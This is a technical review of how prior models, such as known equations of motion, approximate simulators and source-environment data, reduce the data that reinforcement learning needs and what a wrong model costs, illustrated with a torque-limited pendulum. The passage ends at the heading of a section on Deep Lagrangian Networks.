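# Prior Model Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning: Data Savings and the Risks of a Wrong Model

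## What reinforcement learning must learn, and what a prior model supplies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program, called an agent or a learner, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. It is never shown the correct action, so it must work out from the rewards alone how to collect as much reward as possible in the long run. This can take an enormous number of attempts if the learner starts with no prior knowledge. The people who build it often know something that would make most of those attempts unnecessary, such as the laws of motion of a robot arm or a controller that already works fairly well. A *prior model* is a complete or partial description of how the environment behaves that the learner has before it collects any data on the task.

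A reinforcement learning program can make far more attempts in a computer game than on a physical robot. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues (2018), in *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers*, note that one program needed 4.8 million games to learn Go from scratch, and that the physical world cannot be sped up to allow that many trials. One robotics project they describe collected about 800,000 grasps over two months by running 6 to 14 robot arms in parallel, but humanoid robots would be harder to automate in this way. Time can also be short, since a walking robot that damages its knee must learn to limp within minutes for the learning to be useful. Piccinini, Schulze and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning*, add that training on real robots is also constrained by the need for specialised hardware, human supervision and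 safety limits.

Control engineers have long built in prior knowledge by writing down the form of a machine's equations and estimating the numbers in them from measurements. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, calls this discipline, adaptive control, much more mature than reinforcement learning. Bayesian statisticians express prior knowledge as a probability distribution. For example, a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payoff rates can start from a distribution over the rates, revise it after every pull, and compute the best plan, though the computation grows exponentially with the number of pulls.

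Kaelbling and colleagues found that every early robot system they reviewed needed pre-programmed knowledge in addition to its learning algorithm, and they concluded that researchers would have to give up *tabula rasa* learning to solve complex problems. One two-armed robot, for example, learned to juggle a devil-stick for hundreds of hits after about 40 attempts, but its builders had assumed that a linear policy would be enough.

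### A pendulum as a decision problem

Take a rigid rod with a weight at one end and a motor at the other. The task is to swing the weight up from hanging and hold it upright. Wiebe, Babel and colleagues (2022), in *Torque-limited simple pendulum*, published plans and software for building a real one. Without friction, the equation of motion is

$$I\ddot\theta + G\sin\theta = u$$

where $\theta$ is the angle from hanging straight down, $\ddot\theta$ the angular acceleration, $u$ the motor's torque, $I$ the inertia, and $G$ the gravity torque, which equals mass times gravity times length. As Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, explains, a motor whose maximum torque is below $G$ cannot lift the weight directly from every position. It has to rock the rod back and forth and pump in energy, so the right action early on often moves the weight away from the goal.

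The standard formal description of such a task is a Markov decision process. The *state* $s$ contains what the learner needs to know about the present, here the angle and the angular speed. The *action* $a$ is the torque for the next time step, say a twentieth of a second. The *transition* $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A suitable *reward* $r(s,a)$ would be $(1-\cos\theta)/2$, which runs from 0 when the rod hangs to 1 when it stands upright. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes a reward $t$ steps away count $\gamma^t$ times as much as a reward now. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted total cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$. Theorists call this number the effective horizon, and it is roughly how many steps ahead the learner has to consider, which here amounts to five seconds of swinging.

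A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its *value function* $V(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from following the policy from state $s$ onwards. Its *Q-function* $Q(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. A learner that has $Q^\star$, the Q-function of the best policy, can act optimally by taking the action with the largest $Q^\star$ value in each state. On the pendulum, $Q^\star$ can be higher for swinging away from the goal than for pushing towards it, if the push would fail.

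To compute $Q^\star$, start from any guess and apply the *Bellman backup* to every state and action, over and over:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The new estimate is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) gives the standard result that each full sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, about 460 sweeps bring a largest error of 100 down to 1. The sweeps require only computation, so a learner that already has $P$ and $r$ needs no data from the pendulum.

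The learner needs data because $P$ is usually unknown. A *model-based* learner estimates $P$ by counting how often each state followed each state-action pair, then runs the backups with the observed frequencies as probabilities. A *model-free* learner does not estimate $P$. Q-learning, the best-known example, uses each observed transition to move $Q(s,a)$ slightly towards the observed reward plus $\gamma$ times the highest current $Q$-value in the observed next state.

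Whether a learner is model-based or model-free doesn't depend on whether it uses prior knowledge. A model-based learner can start with an empty table of counts. The two reinforcement learners in the package by Wiebe and colleagues are model-free because they treat the dynamics as a black box, but they train in a simulator that integrates the pendulum's equation of motion, so their data come entirely from known physics.

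### The price of starting from scratch

*Sample complexity* is the number of interactions a learner needs to find a policy within a stated distance $\varepsilon$ of the best one, with a stated probability $1-\delta$. Theorists often study it with a *generative model*, an idealised source of data that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner names. In that setting Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, showed that for $S$ states and $A$ actions, estimating $Q^\star$ takes on the order of

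$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, times a logarithmic factor. Later work extended the rate to finding a good policy. In November 2026 Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, removed the last surplus logarithms for the model-based method, which leaves a factor of $\log(SA/\delta)$. They also reported gaps in the lower-bound proof that Azar's group published in 2013, and supplied a new proof for learners that decide in advance how many samples to take of each pair.

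Dividing the pendulum's angle and speed into 50 bins each gives 2,500 states. With 10 possible torques, there are 25,000 state-action pairs.

| Symbol | Meaning | Pendulum | What a change does to the data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ | number of states | 2,500 | 100 angle bins instead of 50: twice as much |
| $A$ | number of actions | 10 | 20 torques: twice as much |
| $1/(1-\gamma)$ | effective horizon | 100 steps | twice the horizon at the same $\varepsilon$: eight times as much |
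| $\varepsilon$ | allowed loss of value | 1 (of at most 100) | half the loss: four times as much |
| $\delta$ | allowed chance of failure | 0.05 | a tenth of the chance: about 14% more |

The data needed grow with the cube of the horizon when the allowed loss is fixed, but a longer horizon also makes the values larger. If the allowed loss is instead a fixed share of the largest possible value, the data needed grow only in proportion to the horizon. Plain Q-learning needs more data than the cubic rate, by one more factor of the horizon. Chi and colleagues cite a process with four states and two actions on which plain Q-learning cannot avoid that extra factor, although refined variants do.

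Multiplying the pendulum's numbers without the logarithm gives 25 billion samples, or forty years at twenty samples a second. This figure helps show how the sample requirement scales, but it is a poor forecast. With the explicit constants of Zurek and Chen, the hardest environment of this size requires between 4 million and 540 trillion samples. A pendulum is far easier. It moves almost deterministically, so one visit to each of the 25,000 pairs would reveal most of what there is to learn, though on a real pendulum the learner would have to swing its way to each of them. Neighbouring states also behave alike, so a neural network can apply what it learns in one state to the next. *Efficient reinforcement learning control for continuum robots based on Inexplicit Prior Knowledge* (2020) states that MBPO, then a leading model-based learner, needs about 5,000 steps on a simple pendulum task. That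 takes about four minutes at twenty steps a second, but the paper still considers such step counts impractical for real robots.

Determinism and smoothness are already prior assumptions, just very mild ones. The equation of motion is a much stronger one.

### What the equation saves

Suppose the learner knows the frictionless equation but not $I$ or $G$. When the rod hangs still, $\sin\theta = 0$ and gravity exerts no torque, so if a motor torque of 1 newton-metre produces an acceleration of 4 radians per second squared, then $I = 0.25$. If the rod is then released from horizontal with the motor off and accelerates downwards at 19.6 radians per second squared, $G = 0.25 \times 19.6 = 4.9$. From these two measurements, the learner can calculate every row of the 25,000-row table, including rows for states the rod has never visited, and then use Bellman backups to compute the optimal values.

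Real sensors are noisy, so engineers take far more than two readings. DFKI's *The Physics of a Simple Pendulum*, from the German research centre where Wiebe's group built the device, describes the procedure. The motor drives the joint along a varied periodic path, and the engineers pick the constants that minimise the squared difference between measured and computed torque. Ordinary least squares is enough, because the torque is linear in the unknown constants even though it is not linear in the angle. (The real device's equation has two friction terms as well, which the frictionless version leaves out.)

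The gap between the number of state-action pairs and the number of model constants widens quickly as a machine gains joints. An acrobot is a two-link pendulum with one motor. Its state consists of two angles and two speeds, which gives 62.5 million state-action pairs at the same grid resolution. In *Adaptive Swing-up and Balancing Control of Acrobot Systems*, Johnson (2009) described the acrobot's dynamics completely with five constants, and found them by least squares without knowing the masses or dimensions beforehand.

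The figures 25,000 and 2 count unknowns, so their ratio is not the ratio of data saved. The number of measurements needed per unknown depends on the noise, the accuracy the task demands and how much the learner already generalises between states. For the pendulum, MBPO's 5,000 steps are a fairer comparison than 25 billion. The saving is still large, but it depends entirely on the equation being right.

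### Kinds of prior knowledge

Someone who writes down the pendulum equation but leaves $I$ and $G$ blank knows the model's form but not its numbers. Adaptive control has always started from this kind of knowledge. Prior knowledge about form, whether an equation, a symmetry or a graph of which variables affect which, is called a *structured prior*. The reverse is just as common. An engineer may know the rod's mass to the gram but have no formula for the gearbox's behavior. Knowing the form usually saves more data because it reduces thousands of unknowns to a few, while knowing the numbers only gives those few a better starting point.

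A *hard prior* is an assumption that the learner cannot give up, whatever the data show, while a *soft prior* is one that enough contrary data can override. A learner that fits $I$ and $G$ in the frictionless equation has a soft prior on the constants and a hard prior on the equation, since no amount of data will make it add a term. The "reflexes" that Kaelbling and colleagues recommended for early robots are soft priors. A programmer supplies reasonable initial behaviour, which keeps the robot out of trouble until it learns something better. A soft prior can act like a hard one in practice. If it gives the truth a one-in-a-billion chance, most robots will wear out before they collect enough data to override it.

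The equation of motion is knowledge of dynamics, but a person can also know what good behaviour looks like while knowing rather little about dynamics. Tedrake derives a swing-up controller from one fact: in a frictionless pendulum, energy changes at the rate $u\dot\theta$, torque times angular velocity. The controller therefore pushes in the direction of motion when the current energy $E$ is below the energy $G$ that the upright position requires, and against it when $E$ is above $G$. This gives $u = -k\dot\theta\,(E - G)$, where $k$ is any positive number. A wrong estimate of the mass does no harm, because it rescales $E - G$ without changing where it crosses zero. Errors in length or gravity shift the target, but only linearly. The rule does nothing for a rod at perfect rest. It also cannot balance the rod once it is up, so a second controller takes over near the top. With that addition,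 it did well in every category of a simulated benchmark in which Wiebe and colleagues compared it with trajectory optimisers and trained policies.

One clear advantage of knowledge of dynamics over knowledge of behaviour is that it still applies when the task changes. The same $I$ and $G$ can be used for balancing, spinning at constant speed, or stopping quickly, whereas the energy rule is good for swinging up.

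### What a wrong prior costs

*Misspecification* means that the prior rules out the true environment or solution, or gives it far too little weight. It can do harm in three ways, any of which can occur without the others.

One risk of a wrong prior is slower learning. Suppose a designer tells the learner that a certain push carries the rod over the top 90% of the time, and gives that belief the weight of 100 imaginary trials. The true rate is 50%. After 100 real trials the learner's estimate is still 70%, and after 900 it is 54%. A learner without a prior would have been close to 50% after the first 100. Data gradually corrects a soft prior like this one, but the correction uses up data that the prior was supposed to save. When learning with a prior is slower or ends worse than learning without it, researchers call this *negative transfer*.

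A wrong hard prior can permanently limit how well an agent performs. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem in algorithms that assume a low-rank transition table, meaning that a small number of hidden factors generates all the transitions. When that assumption is only approximately true, the existing algorithms have an added error that does not vanish with more data. Assumptions about behaviour can also limit performance. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues cite a hand-designed policy for getting hold of a ball. The policy had only four adjustable parameters, so 672 trials were enough to tune it, but nobody knows how much better a richer policy would have done.

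A prior assumption that speeds up learning is often worth using even if it limits the performance the learner can eventually reach. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a robot that quickly gets to 99% of the best possible performance and stops there may be worth more than one that is certain to reach 100% eventually. A learner restricted by a false assumption will often do better than an unrestricted one after a few dozen trials, but probably worse after a few million. In at least some settings, theorists can bound how inaccurate a model can be before it no longer saves data.

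The remaining risk is unsafe action, during learning or in use. Suppose the learner's estimate of the arm's inertia is half the true value, and the learner plans to brake from full speed within 60 degrees. Leaving gravity aside, stopping distance is proportional to inertia, so the arm travels 120 degrees and hits anything in the extra 60. Sample complexity does not measure this harm, because it counts only the number of interactions. Kaelbling and colleagues made the same objection in 1996 to learning theory that ignores every mistake made before a cut-off. With a soft prior on the inertia, the learner would correct its estimate within a few swings, but the collision would already have happened on the first one.

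## When an approximate model of the environment saves data

Engineers rarely have a perfect model of a machine, but they often have one that predicts the next state for every state and action. A pendulum simulator, for example, can do this even if its value for the inertia is a few per cent off. A learner can run Bellman backups in that simulator and compute a full policy before collecting any data from the real pendulum. However, even a model that is nearly right everywhere can fail to save any real data, and theorists have worked out fairly precisely when that happens.

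### How errors in transitions become errors in value

The L1 distance measures how wrong a model is at a given state-action pair. It is the sum, over all next states, of the absolute difference between the model's probability and the true probability. Let $\beta$ be an upper limit on this distance for every state-action pair, and also on the error in the reward. *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* (Feng, Yin and Yang, 2019) calls the L1 distance the total variation distance, but that term usually means half of it, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a push succeeds 90% of the time and the model's probability of success is 89.5%, the L1 distance is 0.01 and the total variation distance, in the usual sense, is 0.005.

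The *simulation lemma*, which goes back to work by Kearns and Singh in 2002, converts $\beta$ into a limit on the error in value. Fix any policy. Let $Q_0$ and $V_0$ be its values in the model and $Q$ and $V$ its values in the real environment. Each Q-value is a reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so the difference splits into three parts:

$$Q_0 - Q = (r_0 - r) + \gamma\sum_{s'}(p_0 - p)\,V_0(s') + \gamma\sum_{s'}p\,\big(V_0(s') - V(s')\big)$$

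With rewards between 0 and 1, the reward difference is at most $\beta$. The middle sum contributes at most $\gamma\beta/(1-\gamma)$, because no value exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$. The last sum contributes at most $\gamma D$, where $D$ is the largest error in Q anywhere. Adding these up gives $D \le \beta/(1-\gamma) + \gamma D$, and therefore

$$D \le \frac{\beta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears twice because a single wrong transition can put the agent in a state worth up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ more or less than it expected, and because the error can recur at every step. The inequality holds for every policy, including the best policy of each environment, so the two optimal Q-functions also differ by at most this much. A learner that uses the model's best policy on the real machine loses at most $2D$, since it may overestimate that policy's value by $D$ and underestimate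 the value of the machine's best policy by $D$. The same reasoning covers errors from a false symmetry or poorly chosen features, once they are expressed as errors in transitions.

The lemma is pessimistic. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that the original bound is quite loose and becomes vacuous at the large discount factors that practitioners use, and it supplies a version that is as tight as possible. A thought experiment shows where some of the slack comes from. Run the model and the real environment side by side under the same policy, and match their random draws as closely as possible. If the total variation distance is at most $\tau = \beta/2$, the two runs separate with probability at most $\tau$ at each step. Once they have separated, their rewards differ by at most 1 per step, and further errors cannot make that any worse. So if the model's rewards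 are exact, the error in Q is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\tau)}$$

This never exceeds the largest possible value, however bad the model is. The simpler formula $\beta/(1-\gamma)^2$ has no such ceiling.

### Discarding actions that cannot be best

Feng and colleagues use the lemma to shrink the learning problem. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Solve the prior model by planning, which gives its optimal Q-function and requires no real data.
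2. In each state, discard every action whose Q-value in the model is more than about $2\beta/(1-\gamma)^2$ below the best one.
3. Learn in the real environment from scratch, but with only the remaining actions.

The factor of 2 allows for errors in both directions, since the model may overrate its favourite action and underrate a competitor by the full $\beta/(1-\gamma)^2$ each. (The exact threshold is lower by $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/2$, because the learner only needs an action that is nearly the best.) If $\overline N$ actions remain in total across all states, the algorithm needs on the order of

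$$\frac{\overline N}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, up to logarithms. This is the rate for learning from scratch with $\overline N$ in place of $SA$. If the model let the learner rule out eight of the pendulum's ten torques in every state, 5,000 state-action pairs would remain out of 25,000 and the learner would need a fifth of the data. The horizon and the accuracy enter exactly as before, because the learner makes no further use of the model after the second step. Like the from-scratch rate, the result assumes a generative model.

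Feng's group also proved a lower bound of the same form. Any algorithm that works for every environment within $\beta$ of the model has to explore all actions within some threshold of the best, though this threshold is smaller than the one their algorithm uses. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.01$, with a best value near 10 and a small $\varepsilon$, the lower bound's threshold is about 0.8 and the algorithm's is 2. If the model has no actions between 0.8 and 2 below the best, the upper and lower bounds agree up to logarithms.

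In the best case, every state of the model has one action that leads all others by more than the threshold. The model's policy is then optimal in the real environment too, and the learner needs no data. In the worst case, all actions tie in every state of the model. The learner cannot discard any of them, so it needs the same order of data as a learner without a model.

The table shows how accurate the model must be. Values range from 0 to 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and from 0 to 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The last column uses the side-by-side argument, so it assumes the model's rewards are exact.

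| $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | Equivalent error in a push's chance of success | Largest error in Q | Gap needed to discard an action | The same gap, side-by-side argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.5 percentage points | 1 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 2.5 percentage points | 5 | 10 | 3.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.05 percentage points | 10 | 20 | 9.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.25 percentage points | 50 | 100 | 40 |

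At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the learner can drop actions that look more than about 2 worse than the best on a scale of 10. At $\beta = 0.05$, the required gap is as large as the scale itself, so the learner can drop essentially no actions. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this happens at $\beta = 0.005$, which corresponds to an error of a quarter of a percentage point in the model's probability that a push succeeds. The side-by-side argument raises the first cut-off from 0.05 to about 0.22 and the second from 0.005 to about 0.02, but the model must still be very accurate when the horizon is long.

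The pendulum is a poor candidate for this method even with a very good model. A wrong torque lasts a twentieth of a second and the next one can largely correct it, so it probably reduces the value by about 1 out of 100. The learner would need $\beta$ below 0.00005 to discard an action with a gap of 1. Pruning suits problems where a single choice has large and lasting consequences, such as taking the wrong motorway exit.

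The limit $\beta$ is also a hard prior. Suppose the model rates one action at 10 and another at 7.5, and the learner assumes that neither figure is off by more than 1. It discards the second action. If the errors are as large as 2, the true values could be 8 and 9.5, and the learner will never discover the mistake because it no longer tries the better action. Someone who is unsure of $\beta$ should therefore overestimate it, and accept that the model will save less data.

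Feng and colleagues ran one small experiment, on a sailing problem with a model whose $\beta$ was at most 0.3. They compared ordinary Q-learning with Q-learning that started from the model's optimal Q-values. The second learner was better at the start, but both needed the same number of samples to reach high rewards. The experiment did not test the pruning algorithm, which with an error that large could discard actions only if $\gamma$ were below 0.4.

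### Why closeness alone is not enough

In *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024) proved that, in the worst case, data from a similar environment does not reduce the order of the number of samples a learner needs. In their setting, the learner has a dataset from a source environment, such as a simulator or the same machine a year earlier, and can act in a target environment whose transitions differ by at most $\alpha$ in total variation distance. Each episode lasts $H$ steps. They showed that for any algorithm there is a source and a target for which it needs on the order of $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ samples from the target, the same as a learner with no source data.

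The proof uses an environment in which the agent starts in one of many states and must reach a good state rather than a bad one. In the source, every action is equally likely to lead to the good state or the bad one. In the target, one action in each starting state is slightly more likely to lead to the good state. No amount of source data can show which action that is, so the learner has to test all the actions in the target, just as it would without a prior.

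The difference between the two environments can be tiny. The theorem applies whenever $\alpha$ is at least $48\varepsilon/H^2$. With episodes of 20 steps and an allowed loss of $1/48$, the smallest shift it covers is 0.0025, or a quarter of a percentage point. If $\alpha$ is below $\varepsilon/H^2$, the source's best policy is already good enough, because by the side-by-side argument it loses at most about $\alpha H^2$ in the target. In the worst case, there is therefore little room between a model that solves the problem by itself and one that saves no data. A close model gives the learner a policy about as good as the model's error allows, which explains the head start in the sailing test, but improving on that policy can take as much data as learning without a model.

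This result is consistent with Feng's upper bound, in which a close model can save most of the data. The source environment in Qu's proof is Feng's worst case, because all its actions have the same value. Knowing $\alpha$ exactly would not help the learner, since no action's value is far enough below the others' to rule it out. Feng's savings come from gaps between the values of actions, and the model's closeness matters only because it determines how large those gaps have to be.

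The same condition appears in bandits, where each action gives a random reward and there are no states. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) derives a lower bound for learners that have old data from a similar bandit. Old data on an action help only if its old average lies below the best action's current average by more than the largest possible shift. For example, if the best slot machine now pays out 80% of the time and payout rates may have moved by up to 10 points, old data on a machine that used to pay out 65% of the time are useful. If that machine used to pay out 75% of the time, the old data don't help, because it could now be the better machine. The lower bound is not tight in general, but the paper's algorithm starts to save data at the same threshold.

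### What a learner gains from knowing how large the shift is

Without value gaps, a learner can still save data if it can find out where the source data are valid. But subtle shifts take a lot of data to detect. It takes about a hundred times as many flips to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time as from one that lands heads 60% of the time. In Qu's hard case, the shift shrinks with $\varepsilon$, so detecting it takes as much data as learning the task.

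Qu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that any shift has a minimum size. For each state-action pair, the source and target transition distributions are either identical or differ by at least $\beta_{\min}$ in total variation distance, and the learner is given $\beta_{\min}$. (They write it as $\beta$, which Feng uses for an upper bound on the error.) Their algorithm, HySRL, works as follows.

HySRL first checks whether looking for the shift is worthwhile. If $\beta_{\min}$ is too small for the required accuracy, or if some pairs are too hard to reach, it ignores the source data and learns from the target alone. Otherwise it explores the target without using rewards, favoring the pairs it has visited least, until it has estimated every transition to within $\beta_{\min}/4$. It then flags each pair whose source and target estimates differ by more than $\beta_{\min}/2$. With enough source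 data, both estimates are accurate enough that this threshold flags every pair whose transitions changed and no others.

In the final stage HySRL learns the task. It uses source data for the unflagged pairs and fresh target data for the flagged ones, and it adds a bonus to the value of uncertain actions so that the agent tries them. It stops when an upper limit on its remaining loss falls below $\varepsilon$. Finding the shift and then learning the task takes a number of target samples on the order of

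$$\frac{S^2AH^2}{\sigma^2\beta_{\min}^2} + \frac{|\mathcal B|H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $|\mathcal B|$ is the number of pairs that changed and $\sigma$ measures how reliably the agent can reach the hardest pair. HySRL skips detection when it would cost more than learning from scratch, so its total never exceeds the order of the from-scratch figure. Detection accounts for the first term, which does not depend on $\varepsilon$. The more accurate the final policy has to be, the more the source data are worth relative to the cost of checking them.

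The GridWorld test used a four-by-four room with 16 states, 4 actions and a horizon of 20 steps. The agent moved in the intended direction 95% of the time. The target room had three traps that the source room lacked, and an agent that entered one could not leave. The traps changed at most 12 of the 64 state-action pairs. Qu's group collected 100,000 episodes in the source room and found that HySRL then learned the optimal policy with about a million samples from the target room, averaged over five runs. BPI-UCBVI, a leading algorithm that learned from the target room alone, converged more slowly.

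This is good evidence that the method works, but it still needs a lot of data. A million samples is 50,000 episodes in a room with 16 squares. The researchers also had to shrink the theoretical exploration bonuses by factors of hundreds or more, because the constants in the theory are so large. Putting the experiment's settings into the formula, without constants or logarithms, gives 51 million samples for learning from scratch and 42 million for HySRL, including 32 million for detection. If the allowed loss were a tenth as large, the figures would be 5.1 billion and 1 billion, much closer to the saving one would expect when only a fifth of the pairs have changed.

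HySRL still performed well when its assumption was false. In a second experiment, Qu's group set HySRL to assume that any shift would be at least 0.45, then introduced shifts of between 0.05 and 0.4. Its policies became only slightly worse and still outperformed those of BPI-UCBVI for the same amount of data. The theory does not guarantee this result, which comes from an easy test in a small room.

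### Bounds for shifts of any size

A minimum shift is a reasonable assumption if a door is either open or shut, but not if a bearing wears down gradually. In *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) object to the assumption for this reason and because the agent may be unable to visit every changed region safely. They replace the minimum with an upper bound, $\nu(s,a)$, on the L1 distance between source and target for each state-action pair.

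The MIN-UCB-VI algorithm keeps two optimistic estimates of every Q-value, one from target data alone and one from pooled source and target data. The pooled estimate includes an allowance for the possible shift between source and target, which is larger when more of the data come from the source. Both estimates are upper limits on the true value, so the algorithm can safely use the smaller one. If the possible shift is large, the pooled estimate is the higher of the two, and the learner behaves as if it had no source data.

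Wu and colleagues measure success by *regret*, the total reward the learner loses during learning compared with the best policy. Source data for a state-action pair reduce their bound only if the value gap there exceeds roughly $H^3\nu$, ignoring constants. Their lower bound has the same form, with $H^2\nu$ in place of $H^3\nu$. As in Feng's analysis, the model's error must be small relative to the gap between actions, and a longer horizon makes this condition much harder to satisfy.

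They tested the algorithm on a GridWorld of the same size but without traps. The agent moved as intended 95% of the time in the target and 75%, 45% or 25% of the time in the source. MIN-UCB-VI had lower regret than the learner without source data in all comparisons. The theory does not explain this gain, so worst-case bounds can evidently be far too pessimistic for an ordinary problem. With a horizon of 20, no value gap can exceed 20, so the bound guarantees a saving only if $\nu$ is below 0.0025, and the smallest shift in the experiment was 0.4.

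The same experiments also showed negative transfer. When the shift was large, a learner that always relied on the estimate with source data did worse than one with no source data. Another learner, which pooled the data without allowing for the shift, got much worse when it had 1,000 source trajectories, because more data made it more confident in the wrong transitions. For example, suppose a learner has seen a move 1,000 times in a source where it succeeds 45% of the time and 100 times in a target where it succeeds 95% of the time. Its pooled estimate is just under 50%, with the narrow margin of error that 1,100 observations would normally justify.

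All of this requires the learner to know a valid $\nu$. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Cheung and Lyu that in bandits with biased old data, no algorithm is guaranteed to beat a learner without those data unless it has some information about the bias. If the shift is unknown, a learner can try several guesses and favour the ones that work. Wu's group found that the guarantee for such a scheme can be worse than that of ordinary learning by a factor of $H\sqrt{SA}$, or 160 in their GridWorld. In their setting, it remains an open problem whether a learner can exploit source data with an unknown shift and still never do worse than it would without them.

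### A model with a single mistake

One can also count a model's errors instead of limiting their size. Jiang (2018), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model*, studied a simulator that is exactly right except at one state-action pair, unknown to the learner. In the worst case the simulator is useless, and the amount of real data needed still grows with the number of states.

Jiang illustrates this with a grid in which a wall with one gate separates the agent from a reward, and an episode ends if the agent runs into an obstacle. The simulator's only error is that it has solid wall where the gate should be, but without knowing where the gate is, the agent has to try every section of the wall. A simulator with the gate in the wrong place is no better, because once the agent hits the wall there and corrects the error, the simulator's wall is solid again.

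These examples suggest that a few mistakes do little harm if the model is optimistic and stays optimistic however many of its mistakes the learner corrects. A model is optimistic if its best policy looks at least as good as the best real policy. A simulator that shows the true gate and a few false ones meets this condition. The agent may try the false gates first, but each failure removes one of them and the true gate remains.

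Jiang's repair algorithm uses this idea. It runs the model's best policy in the real environment and stops if the reward is close to what the model predicted. Otherwise, it keeps running that policy until it has enough data on some state-action pair, adds those data to the model and plans again. The number of real trajectories depends on the number of state-action pairs where the model is wrong, but not on the total number of states or actions. If the model is not optimistic enough, the guarantee weakens gradually, and the learner matches the lowest optimal value among all partly corrected versions of the model.

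Engineers often cannot edit a complicated simulator, so a second algorithm leaves it unchanged. This algorithm ends a simulated episode whenever the agent reaches a state-action pair that real data have shown the simulator models incorrectly. The agent learns to avoid these pairs, so it can miss a good route that passes through one. In return, the bound on the number of trajectories depends on $H^2$ instead of $H^4$. With five such pairs, a horizon of 20 and an allowed loss of 0.1 out of 1, the leading terms come to 10 million trajectories, compared with 4 billion for the repair algorithm. Neither number is practical, and the results are of interest mainly for environments with so many states that learning from scratch would be hopeless.

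Jiang also proved that the learner has to alternate between the model and the real environment. If it collects all its real data before it consults the model, it loses the benefit even when the model is optimistic, because the model is mainly useful here for guiding where the learner explores.

Counting errors has a drawback for physical machines. The pendulum moves almost deterministically, so if a slightly wrong inertia puts the next state in the neighbouring grid cell, the L1 distance is 2, the largest possible. Nearly every pair could then count as wrong, although neighbouring cells have almost the same value. Jiang therefore offers a milder definition that counts a pair as wrong only if the error noticeably changes the expected value of the next state. Jiang's version of the simulation lemma also weights each error by how often the policy visits the pair. *Theoretical Foundations and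 Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives a related bound for fitting simulators that weights errors in proportion to how often the policies under test encounter them.

Weighting errors this way better predicts how a particular policy will perform, but it does not show whether a different policy would be better. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, study this problem in a system that drifts after engineers have calibrated the simulator. One of their examples is a shop that plans its orders from old sales figures. If it sells out every week, it learns that customers wanted at least what it stocked, but not whether they would have bought more. Refitting the simulator to the new sales figures does not help, because the figures include no outcome for a larger order.

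Parikh's group showed that when the drift affects only an action that the policy never takes, the loss compared with the best fixed policy grows with the square of the time the system runs. It grows this fast because the shop misses the opportunity every week and the opportunity keeps getting bigger. An error that makes an action look too good tends to correct itself, because the agent tries the action and gets less reward than predicted, but an error that makes an action look too bad can last indefinitely. The agent can find that error only by taking an action that the simulator rates poorly, and if the simulator is right, every such trial loses reward.

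## Building known equations into the learned dynamics

Engineers often know that a machine obeys the laws of mechanics without knowing its masses, its friction or the exact shape of its parts. This is not enough to build a simulator, but it rules out most of the models a learner might otherwise consider. The learner can fit a model whose form comes partly from physics, then use it to plan or to train a policy. Such models usually predict better than ordinary neural networks when the physics is right. If the physics leaves something out, such as friction, some error remains no matter how much data the learner collects.

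### Where the physics goes

Piccinini and colleagues sort these methods by where physics enters. *Physics-guided* learning puts it into the inputs or the data, *physics-encoded* learning builds it into the model's architecture, and *physics-informed* learning adds it to the loss, which training minimizes. In their survey, 71% of the methods encode physics in the architecture. They found few systematic comparisons of the effects of combining the three.

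All three approaches can be applied to a pendulum. A physics-guided learner could receive the sine and cosine of the angle instead of the angle itself, so it doesn't have to learn that 359 degrees and 1 degree are nearly the same position. A physics-encoded network could output an energy, from which a fixed formula computes the acceleration. A physics-informed learner could train an ordinary network to predict acceleration directly and penalize predictions that violate the equation of motion during training.

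Architecture is normally a hard prior, because no setting of the network's weights can break the built-in formula. A change of inputs is also a hard prior if it discards information. For example, a learner given only the sine and cosine of the rod's angle cannot represent a cable that tightens with every full turn of the rod.

A penalty in the loss acts as a soft prior, which data can override, only if the designer reduces its weight $\lambda$ as the data accumulate. Suppose the penalty uses the frictionless equation, but real friction slows the rod by 0.1 radians per second squared at a certain speed. Training minimises the average squared prediction error plus $\lambda$ times the average squared violation of the equation. The best prediction then includes only $1/(1+\lambda)$ of the friction. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1, the model learns half of the friction, however many measurements are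 added.

### How a Deep Lagrangian Network works

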